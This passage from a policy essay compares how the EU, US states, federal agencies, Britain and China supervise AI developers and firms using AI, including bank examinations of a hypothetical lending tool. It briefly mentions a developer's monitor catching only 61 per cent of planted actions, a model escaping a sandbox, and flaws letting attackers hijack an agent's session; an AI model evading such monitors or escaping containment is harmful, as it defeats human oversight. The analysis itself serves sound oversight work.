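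Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers this conduct, because it exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. The exemption is a stronger defence for OpenAI's unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could buy. The Commission may also argue that a developer's containment practices affect the models it sells. If the Commission loses, it would have no clear power over Calder's coding agent until Calder sold the underlying model in the EU.

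Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would help little against a model that has never gone on sale.

### California: disclosure backed by lawsuits

SB 53 takes a different approach, which Ziosi and colleagues call "trust but verify" because companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence that government bodies can then check. The law provides more clearly for the trust than for the verification. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report to the public and to Cal OES, but the law does not let Cal OES inspect the company or test a model.

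The state Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation and can subpoena documents when investigating one. A developer commits a violation if it breaks its own framework, so if Calder's published framework includes the 90 per cent standard, its monitor's 61 per cent result could be the basis of a lawsuit. This rule also gives Calder a reason to promise less. Calder may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. If the framework promised only "appropriate monitoring", the Attorney General would find it much harder to prove a violation.

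The small penalty is another weakness. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to about $600 million. If repeating the monitor tests would delay a product and cost Calder $10 million, a $1 million fine would be cheaper even if it were certain. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent, but only for violations that become public.

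#### Verifiers and auditors

California has also begun to regulate the people who check AI companies. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 in the same week as SB 813, which covers verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria that verification organisations must meet.

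These laws regulate how well checks are done but do not give officials the right to carry them out. In the same order, Newsom asked experts whether the state should require large developers to host verification organisations in their labs and have them verify safety reports, which suggests that SB 813 does not already require this. If a certified organisation found Calder's monitor inadequate, it could recommend a correction, but Calder could decline to make it.

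### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office inside the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS), which already examines the state's banks and insurers. Alston & Bird point out that this gives DFS direct authority over AI developers outside finance. The office will run the incident reporting system and receive developers' risk assessments.

According to Davis Polk, the office and the Attorney General can each enforce certain duties that New York's RAISE Act places on large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* puts the penalties for failing to report or making false statements at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

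New York's legislature originally passed a tougher bill, which would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have judged the model itself. The Attorney General could also have read each developer's unredacted safety protocol, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The final version follows California's law more closely, and the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

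New York differs from California mainly in that its office could take on a larger role. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the office can write its own rules. It could use them to ask for fuller evidence, such as the test results behind a risk summary, and could draw on its DFS colleagues' experience of reading firms' records sceptically. But a court could strike down any rule that went beyond the act, and the act does not plainly allow inspections or compulsory model tests.

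Illinois relies on private auditors. Large developers there must undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop. They also need a disclosure statement to operate in the state, which gives officials more than a fine to threaten them with. If the audit covers the monitoring section of Calder's framework, the auditor is likely to discover that Calder misses its own standard. Like Marlow's private auditor, it could report the problem but not order Calder to fix it.

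### Federal testing by agreement

The US government tests frontier models mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. CAISI works by agreement with developers and cannot compel them to hand over a model or fix one. It can test a downloadable model without the developer's help, as it did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025.

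Voluntary testing can still lead to quick corrections. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It had a strong incentive to act because the flaws threatened its own customers. CAISI would have had less influence if the fix had meant delaying a launch.

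A president cannot close this gap by executive order alone, because such an order can direct federal agencies but can compel companies only where a statute already allows it. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, to require reports on large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His 2026 executive order on AI did not make CAISI a regulator. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California in November, still described the federal approach as voluntary.

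The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to file special reports on their business without suspecting a violation, a supervisory power that AI debates often overlook. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they tested and monitored companion chatbots. The FTC could ask Calder about its monitor in the same way, but it could order a correction only if it found a deceptive or unfair practice. If Calder had advertised a 90 per cent catch rate, that might qualify.

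### Britain and China

Britain set up its AI Security Institute without statutory powers. Like CAISI, it tests models with developers' consent and cannot punish them.

Other British regulators can do more within their own fields. The data-protection regulator can demand information, inspect premises, order changes and impose fines. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary notice against Snap, whose chatbot used OpenAI's technology, because Snap seemed not to have properly assessed the privacy risks to children. Snap revised its assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without a fine, much as bank examiners would handle a finding. The regulator could have done the same for Calder's monitor only if the problem involved personal data.

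China's regulators have the broadest powers over AI services offered to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before launching a service that could influence public opinion. Officials can inspect providers and require them to explain their training data and algorithms. They can order corrections or suspend a service, and other laws allow fines. A separate regulation lets police enter internet companies' offices and machine rooms to check their security.

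The tests mostly concern a chatbot's answers to users. Under a 2024 standard, developers should prepare at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks, of which political content is the most prominent. Reviewers read the answers to a random sample of 1,000, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. This is a clearer pass mark than most Western developers face, but a model that meets it could still escape from a sandbox. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so the rules would not cover Calder's coding agent.

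### The powers compared

The table covers laws already enacted, including those that take effect in 2027.

| Regulator | Demand documents | Enter premises | Test models | Order a correction | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, models | Yes | No | Yes, if it has one of two reasons | Yes, up to a recall | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Office, systems built on a developer's own model | Yes | Yes, in the EU | Yes | Yes | Fines and daily penalties |
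| California, SB 53 | Fixed reports; subpoenas in an investigation | No | No | Not directly | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Fixed reports; its own rules may add to them | No express power | No express power | Enforces certain duties | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | Disclosure statement and reports | Relies on private auditors | Relies on private auditors | Auditors cannot order one | Developers need a current statement to operate |
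| US, CAISI | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | No | No |
| China, public AI services | Yes | Yes | Yes, before launch | Yes | Suspension, and fines under other laws |

Only the EU and China combine standing access with discretion to require changes, so only they have true supervision. China's system is older and more intrusive, but it mostly serves to control content. The EU's system better fits the dangers of frontier models, though the Commission has so far publicly used only its weakest power. The main gap in the EU's coverage is models that never go on sale.

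California and New York require disclosure and punish firms that disclose falsely or not at all. California can also sue a company for breaking its own promises. Illinois also requires a yearly check by someone other than the developer, which is better than unverified reports but leaves corrections up to the firm. CAISI and the British institute may know much more about a model than a state attorney general does, but unlike the attorney general, they can do nothing if the developer ignores them.

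### Proposals to stop a dangerous model

Two California bills would add powers that SB 53 lacks. According to Newsweek, AB 1 would let Cal OES issue emergency orders suspending a model's training, use or release. Officials could then stop Calder's coding agent immediately, even inside the company. SB 27 would let Cal OES act before an incident by limiting the computing power that developers use for frontier research, requiring them to devote a minimum share to reducing risk, and delaying the internal use of models that automate AI research.

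Both bills resemble recommendations that Newsom published on 18 November 2026, and none of these proposals is law yet. The recommendations call for safety standards set by the state instead of by companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown. Developers would have to prepare and verify a way to shut a model down. The state could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models design their own successors.

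The emergency order is the most useful of these ideas, because it is the counterpart of stopping Marlow's new lending until the bank fixes its valuations. It also carries the greatest risk of error. Cal OES mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes, and would have to decide within hours whether a model was dangerous. A short time limit on each order and a quick review by people who had not issued it would reduce the damage from a mistake. A compute cap is harder to design well, because better methods could let a company create the same danger with less computing.

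U.S. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A company that ignored a single violation for 100 days could owe $25 million, so the bill would deter delay better than California's single fines do.

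#### Federal override

Congress could instead prevent the states from acting. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a federal statute can displace state laws on the same subject (preemption). The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that would override state laws on model development for three years, has authors from both parties and would also set up a federal framework, according to Newsweek. Nobody has formally introduced it.

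How much a three-year override would block depends largely on what counts as regulating "development". SB 27's limits on research computing and AB 1's power to suspend training almost certainly would count. It is less clear whether a duty to report an incident that harmed people would, because that duty applies after the harm has occurred. At its recent pace of one Opus model every three months, Anthropic would release about twelve versions during the override. The effect of that gap depends on how much the federal framework puts in place of the overridden laws. If CAISI's testing stayed voluntary, no American official would have the power to punish a frontier developer for a poor safety report.

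President Trump has also tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so these lawsuits need a legal ground. Developers can also sue, and they have several constitutional arguments against supervision in particular.

### Searches and warrants

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. The warrant is fairly easy to get, because a judge can issue it without evidence of wrongdoing if a neutral inspection plan selected the employer.

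The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it allowed police to inspect a Brooklyn car junkyard without a warrant, and set three conditions for such searches:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The law tells owners to expect inspections, and limits their time, place and scope.

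*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made the exception for closely regulated industries harder to use. Los Angeles had required hotels to show police their guest records on demand. The Court struck down the requirement by five votes to four because hotels had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. It had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It declined to add hotels because running one did not pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

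No court has decided whether frontier AI is a closely regulated industry, and so falls under the exception to the usual warrant requirement for inspections. The danger of the most capable models supports including it, but existing regulation is thin, and hardly any official has ever inspected a developer. A short history of regulation doesn't necessarily rule an industry out. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Court gave nuclear power as an example of a new and dangerous industry that the exception should be able to cover. A court is therefore more likely to accept inspections under a detailed safety statute than under a law like SB 53.

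Calder's examiners could get a warrant for a single examination under a published inspection schedule, so whether AI developers fall under the warrant exception for closely regulated industries matters less in that case. Permanent access is more doubtful, because a warrant authorises a particular search. Evaluators based in a developer's offices all year would need the company's consent or that exception. AB 1's state-assigned evaluators could be the first real test of permanent access.

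### Demands for documents and data

Courts give regulators more latitude when they ask for documents. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency's demand is valid if the agency has authority to make it, the request is clear enough, and the information is reasonably relevant. An agency can investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. It could probably demand the records of all 30,000 sessions from Calder's pilot, but a request for "every document about safety" might be too vague.

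A company can still refuse and make the agency go to court, which could take longer than the model stays in use. Banks rarely do this, because their supervisors have many other ways to put pressure on them.

Continuous data feeds have weaker legal support. The Supreme Court has upheld laws that make banks keep records and report certain transactions. But in 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law requiring Airbnb and similar companies to hand over data on their listings every month, partly because the companies could not challenge a demand before complying. A requirement that developers send regulators their logs daily is untested in court. A statute would be safer if it specified which data regulators need and let the company object to a judge while preserving the records.

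### Trade secrets and compelled speech

A developer's training methods can be trade secrets worth billions, which the law treats as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may have to compensate a company if it promises to keep the company's secrets and then discloses them. Sharing secrets confidentially with a supervisor is much less of a problem than publishing them.

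SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from their public documents, and it exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from California's public records law. As a result, outsiders cannot easily tell whether Cal OES responds sensibly to the reports and summaries it receives.

AI developers also lack a protection that banks have. Under federal law, a bank can give its supervisor a confidential memo from its lawyers and keep the right to withhold it from others. Most courts would not let a company do this without a statute, so Calder's lawyers might advise it not to give a regulator an analysis of the monitor's failure, in case an injured customer later demanded it. A law on AI supervision could copy the bank rule.

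The First Amendment limits what governments can make companies say. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts readily allow requirements to disclose plain facts about a product, but they are stricter when a company must give opinions on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against two California laws on this ground. One required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The other required websites to assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful material. The court objected to this requirement even though the assessments went to the state confidentially.

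That second ruling threatens laws that require risk reports. A developer could argue that an estimate of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe is also an opinion. The state could reply that the estimate concerns what a product can do, whereas the children's law pushed companies to suppress lawful speech. That reply is persuasive for cyberattacks and sandbox escapes, but less so for harm from what a model tells people. A requirement to report how many planted actions Calder's monitor caught would be safest from this challenge, because that number is a measured fact.

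Courts have begun to consider such arguments for AI. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a different law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets and compelled its speech. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. The dispute concerns facts about data, so it does not settle how courts would treat an assessment of danger.

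### Fines, juries and emergency orders

A federal supervisor might be unable to fine a developer without going to court. The Securities and Exchange Commission used an in-house judge to impose a $300,000 penalty on a hedge fund manager. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury, because the agency sought a financial penalty for something close to ordinary fraud.

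Nobody knows how far this reasoning extends to AI safety. A developer accused of lying about its tests would have a strong claim to a jury trial. The claim would be weaker for a developer accused of breaking a technical testing rule, because in *Atlas Roofing* (1977) the Court let an agency impose penalties under new workplace safety rules that had no counterpart in older law. *Jarkesy* narrowed that precedent but did not overrule it.

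The state laws avoid most of this difficulty. The Seventh Amendment does not bind the states, although their own constitutions protect jury trials, and California's Attorney General has to sue in court anyway. Suing is slow, however, and a lawsuit over one model's monitor could outlast several later models.

*Jarkesy* concerned financial penalties, so orders to stop or correct a practice raise a separate issue. The Constitution normally requires a fair hearing before the government interferes with a business, but it allows officials to act first in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt dangerous mining immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. The same principle could support AB 1's emergency orders if developers got a prompt hearing. However, a mine inspector can usually point to the hazard, while officials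 who suspended Calder's agent might have only a test result whose meaning was disputed.

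## How sector regulators examine firms that use AI

Bank examiners face few of these constitutional obstacles when they look at a bank's use of AI, because they already have standing access to the bank. They can ask about an AI system in the same meeting where they ask about loans. Regulators of insurers, medical devices and employers also have powers over some uses of AI, though most see less of a firm than a bank examiner does.

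### What bank examiners ask

In 2026 AI became a regular subject of routine US bank examinations. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk work, such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. They asked what data a tool could access, whether it could infer things it was not supposed to know, and who had the authority to shut it down. They also asked whether vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's standards, and how the bank would leave a vendor after a security breach.

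*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October three US regulators were also asking about Chinese-developed technology and whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. Most of this comes from unnamed sources, who said in June that examiners were still learning how banks used AI and were not yet telling banks what to do.

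State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, and their umbrella group has published a common guide to examining AI. The guide sets out the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### Guidance that leaves out generative AI

Banks have used statistical models to score borrowers for decades, and a faulty model can lead a bank to approve bad loans or refuse good ones. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on this "model risk". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, which excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. The guidance covers how banks test, validate and monitor their models, including those from vendors, and who is responsible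 for them. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance is not enforceable, and examiners will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. They can still object when weak risk management is linked to an unsafe practice or a violation of law, as KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* points out.

The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks therefore have detailed guidance for a conventional credit score but none for a language model that reads the same application. Use of the excluded systems is growing. The OCC expects that banks may extend them to "material financial decisions" (Goodwin, *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, 2026). JPMorgan Chase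 planned to deploy agents that can work for hours without human involvement (Tolomia, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, 2026).

American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks must still manage the risks of generative AI. That is correct, but without a shared standard, two teams of examiners may judge the same tool differently. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September state attorneys general asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies.

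The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, which it called the first of its kind. Following a recent executive order, the OCC (2026) refers to AI in the framework as "super intelligence". The framework has sixteen components, from a tool's permitted uses to internal audit, and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. Banks usually follow such documents closely anyway, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

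The April guidance sorts tools by the technique they use, whereas the November framework sorts them by what could happen if they fail. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The April guidance would not cover either of them. Sorting by consequence is the better approach, because losing money harms a customer just as much when the software is simple.

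### One lending tool under review

Suppose Marlow buys a tool from a software company, Pallant, for assessing personal loan applications. The tool uses a language model made by Calder to estimate an applicant's income from their bank statements. It then uses a conventional statistical model to estimate the chance of default from that income and the applicant's credit history. The tool recommends approving or refusing the loan, and a loan officer makes the decision.

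Only the second part is a "model" under the April guidance, and Marlow's $6 billion in assets puts it far below the size at which the agencies expect the guidance to matter most. Marlow's examiners therefore rely mainly on the November framework.

The examiners start with Marlow's inventory, its list of AI systems. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that an inventory may link each system's permitted uses to its owner, origin and degree of autonomy. Marlow's entry describes the tool as advisory and names Pallant as the supplier. But the records show that loan officers followed 97 per cent of its recommendations, usually within a minute, so in practice the tool makes most decisions. The entry also leaves out Calder, whose updates can change the tool's behaviour without any action by Marlow or Pallant.

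#### Validation

Marlow relied on Pallant's own validation, which found that the language model estimated income correctly 96 per cent of the time. The examiners ask Marlow to repeat the test on 300 old applications for which staff had confirmed the income. The model gets 12 wrong, which is again 96 per cent accuracy. However, 8 of the 12 errors concern the 45 applicants with two jobs:

| Applicants | Number tested | Incomes misread | Error rate |
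|---|---|---|---|
| One job | 255 | 4 | 1.6% |
| Two jobs | 45 | 8 | 18% |

The model had often counted only the larger wage, so the statistical model worked correctly but used the wrong income. A bank that validated only the part covered by the April guidance would have missed this error.

Examiners also compare the refusal letters with the scores. US law entitles refused applicants to the main reasons for the decision, but a language model can write a plausible reason that played no part in it.

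#### Unequal outcomes

Marlow next checks whether the tool approves some groups much less often than others. US lenders generally may not ask personal-loan applicants for their sex or race, so they have to estimate these from names and addresses. A common first measure is:

impact ratio = approval rate of one group / approval rate of the comparison group

Over six weeks the tool recommended approving 1,240 of 2,000 men (62 per cent) and 720 of 1,500 women (48 per cent). The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.77. Lenders often investigate a ratio below 0.8, a rough threshold borrowed from US employment guidelines.

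A low ratio does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in income or debts. At Marlow, though, more of the women have two jobs, and the tool did not add up all their wages. Pallant corrects this, and Marlow runs the same applications again. Approvals rise to 63 per cent for men and 55 per cent for women, so the ratio is now 0.87. Marlow should then check whether another version of the tool could predict defaults equally well with a smaller gap.

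The OCC's examiners probably would not have asked for this test. In July 2025 the OCC told them to stop examining banks for "disparate impact", which occurs when a policy that treats everyone alike harms one group more. Marlow still has a reason to run the test, because some states enforce their own laws. That month, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that it had not adequately tested its AI underwriting for disparate impact.

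#### Drift

A tool can become less accurate because its applicants change or because its supplier changes it. Defaults may take a year or more to reveal this, so lenders also watch the distribution of scores. One common measure is the population stability index:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The sum covers each band of scores. When Marlow introduced the tool, 20 per cent of applicants had low scores, 50 per cent had medium scores and 30 per cent had high scores. Six months later the shares were 35, 45 and 20 per cent, which gave an index of 0.13. Lenders often investigate a value above 0.1 and treat one above 0.25 as a major shift.

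The index cannot show whether Marlow's applicants have become poorer or Calder has updated its model. To find out, Marlow can run the same 500 old applications through the tool every week. If their scores change, the tool has changed.

#### Switching it off

Marlow's head of lending can disable the tool within minutes, which answers the examiners' question about a kill switch. The examiners then ask what would happen the next morning. The tool handles 120 applications a day. Four Marlow officers can still assess applications without it, at about 15 a day each, so half of each day's applications would go unprocessed. Managers facing that backlog would be tempted to keep a faulty tool running. Marlow needs to train more staff, or decide in advance which applications can wait, and then practise for a day without the tool. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European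 Central Bank have a related concern and are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

#### What the examiners can require

The examiners might not be able to make Marlow correct any of this. Under the OCC's narrower standard, they can issue a finding only if the tool breaks banking law or threatens material financial harm. A tool that wrongly refuses good borrowers costs Marlow some interest, but the applicants bear most of the harm. If personal loans are a small part of Marlow's business, the examiners may only be able to make an observation. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop these limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. Her concern was cyberattacks, which can ruin a bank and so meet the new standard more easily than unfair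 refusals.

### Insurers' use of AI

US insurance supervisors are more systematic about finding out which AI systems firms use. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the state regulators, has drafted an AI evaluation tool with four parts. According to Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026), the first part measures how much an insurer uses AI, the second covers governance, the third collects details of high-risk systems, and the fourth covers their data.

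Supervisors can start with the first part of the tool and use the others to look more closely where the answers justify it. An insurer with only trivial uses of AI could stop after the first part. Twelve states began piloting the tool in March 2026. The NAIC (2026) reports that they used it in financial examinations, in reviews of how insurers treat customers, and in more general inquiries.

Regulators can choose whether to use the tool, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025). The tool is a questionnaire, so an insurer with a poor inventory of its AI systems will give inaccurate answers in good faith. It is most useful during an examination, when officials can compare the answers with claims files. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) reported that company surveys would run until 30 September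 and that a revised version of the tool would be released for public comment.

### Approving a medical device's future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly regulates the makers of medical AI, not the hospitals that use it. It reviews many AI devices before they go on sale, and a maker that later changes the software may have to apply again. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

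Suppose a company sells software that detects lung tumours in scans. Its plan allows retraining on new scans if the new version finds at least 90 per cent of the tumours in a fixed test set and does no worse for any age group. A version that meets both conditions can go to hospitals immediately. The company needs a new approval if it wants the software to detect heart disease as well.

This is close to the rule Calder lacked when it kept training a model after testing it. A developer and a supervisor could agree in advance which tests every new version must pass. The approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its uses or set a pass mark for each. It also covers little of how a hospital uses the device. A hospital's patients may differ from those in the test set, and its doctors may stop looking carefully at scans the software has marked as clear.

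### The EU's postponed duties

The EU AI Act puts duties on both the maker and the deployer of a high-risk system. The maker must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. The deployer must follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If a bank uses a credit-scoring tool like Marlow's, the financial supervisor would normally enforce these duties, so the same officials could examine both the loans and the software.

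None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. The European Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need were not ready. That is a fair reason, since a duty to be "accurate" means little until somebody specifies how to measure accuracy.

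The delay could have a lasting effect, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use on the starting date unless their design later changes significantly. A company that launches a credit-scoring tool in November 2027 may avoid duties that would apply if it launched the same tool a month later. Language models change so often that many tools will probably lose the exemption, but companies and supervisors may disagree about which changes are significant.

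### A hiring law with little inspection

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates. They must get an independent audit of the tool for bias, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city introduced these duties without examiners.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the city had found one. The 17 are only potential violations, but a few doubtful cases would not explain so large a difference.

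*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the city had done little inspection on its own initiative and handled complaints inconsistently. Complaints were a poor basis for enforcement anyway. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), notes that candidates often do not know an AI tool has screened them. An employer that hides its tool therefore attracts fewer complaints than one that discloses it.

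The law also lets employers judge whether it covers them. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that the law applies only if the tool plays a predominant role in the decision. In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 bias audits. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, since an employer with no audit may not use a tool, or may have decided that its managers play the larger part in the decision.

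An examiner could settle the question for one employer in a few days by checking the hiring software's logs. These would show how many candidates the tool had rejected before anyone read their applications, much as Marlow's records showed how rarely loan officers disagreed. The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, but more complaints and better website checks will not reveal a tool that an employer has never mentioned.

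### What a deployer's examiner cannot see

An examiner with full access to a deployer may still be unable to explain a fault in the AI it uses. Marlow's examiners know that the tool misread incomes, but not why. Pallant can only pass the question on to Calder. The examiners cannot see what Calder trained the model on, how it tests updates or whether its engineers already knew about the error. A hospital inspector who finds invented details in AI-written notes has the same problem.

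US guidance from 2023 expects each bank to manage the risks of its suppliers, which works best when the bank has some bargaining power. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) reports that bank trade groups still support the guidance but observe that suppliers are gaining market power. The Systemic Risk Centre's 2025 essay compares banks' reliance on outside AI models to their reliance on cloud computing. Calder has little reason to show its test records to a bank of Marlow's size, especially one that buys through Pallant.

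Examiners can learn more by comparing banks in a horizontal examination. Suppose the model makes another kind of error in one application in 5,000. Marlow receives about 2,500 applications a month, so it would see the error once every two months and might take it for a clerical slip. Two hundred similar banks would together see about 100 cases a month. Comparing them could reveal a fault that no single bank would notice, though it would not identify the cause.

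#### Legal routes to the supplier

Financial regulators have three laws that let them follow a bank's work to its suppliers:

| Law | Which suppliers it covers | Main powers | Known use on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Bank Service Company Act | Those that perform certain services for a bank | Examine the work as if the bank had done it itself | Hard to know, because examination reports are confidential |
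| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Technology suppliers that EU authorities designate as critical | Demand information, inspect premises, recommend changes | The first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses but no specialist AI developer |
| UK regime for critical third parties | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | Demand information, order changes, restrict services to financial firms | The Treasury had designated no company by January 2026 |

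The US law dates from 1962, making it the oldest, and does not require anyone to designate the supplier first. It covers services that a bank "causes to be performed" for it "by contract or otherwise", which might include those of a subcontractor such as Calder. But Congress was thinking of clerical and bookkeeping work, which fairly well describes reading income from a bank statement but not training a general-purpose model. Examiners might therefore be able to review how Calder runs the model for Marlow, but not how Calder built it.

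Examiners can also have difficulty getting access in practice. In 2019, Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon let them read some documents on its own laptops but not take anything away.

Under DORA, the authorities could already inspect how Microsoft hosts an OpenAI model for European banks. They could not inspect how OpenAI trains the model unless they designated OpenAI too. They can fine a designated supplier for refusing to provide information, but their recommendations are not binding. If a supplier rejects a recommendation, a national supervisor can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. In January 2026 a British parliamentary committee urged the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

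All three laws suit some AI problems better than others. DORA and the British regime mainly address whether a service is secure and will keep running. If Calder's model went offline and stopped lending at 200 banks, the failure would clearly fall under them. They would apply much less well to a model that stayed online but misread the incomes of people with two jobs.

The EU AI Act provides a more direct route to the developer. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to inform companies that build on their models about the models' abilities and limits. If a national authority is investigating a high-risk system and cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. A financial supervisor could use this to trace an error at a bank back to the developer, but it will have few high-risk duties to investigate until December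 2027.

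## The staff, money and access an AI supervisor needs

A bank supervisor that asks the AI Office about a faulty model will get a useful answer only if the Office's staff have time to investigate. The nuclear and national-bank regulators in the United States each have thousands of staff and cover most of their costs by charging the firms they regulate. The bodies that might supervise AI developers are far smaller, and many of their staff work on research or guidance rather than on particular companies.

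### Present staff and budgets

The figures for nuclear power and national banks are rounded and date from 2024. For the three AI bodies, the last column assumes that they divide the staff shown among five frontier developers.

| Body | Staff | Budget | Staff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
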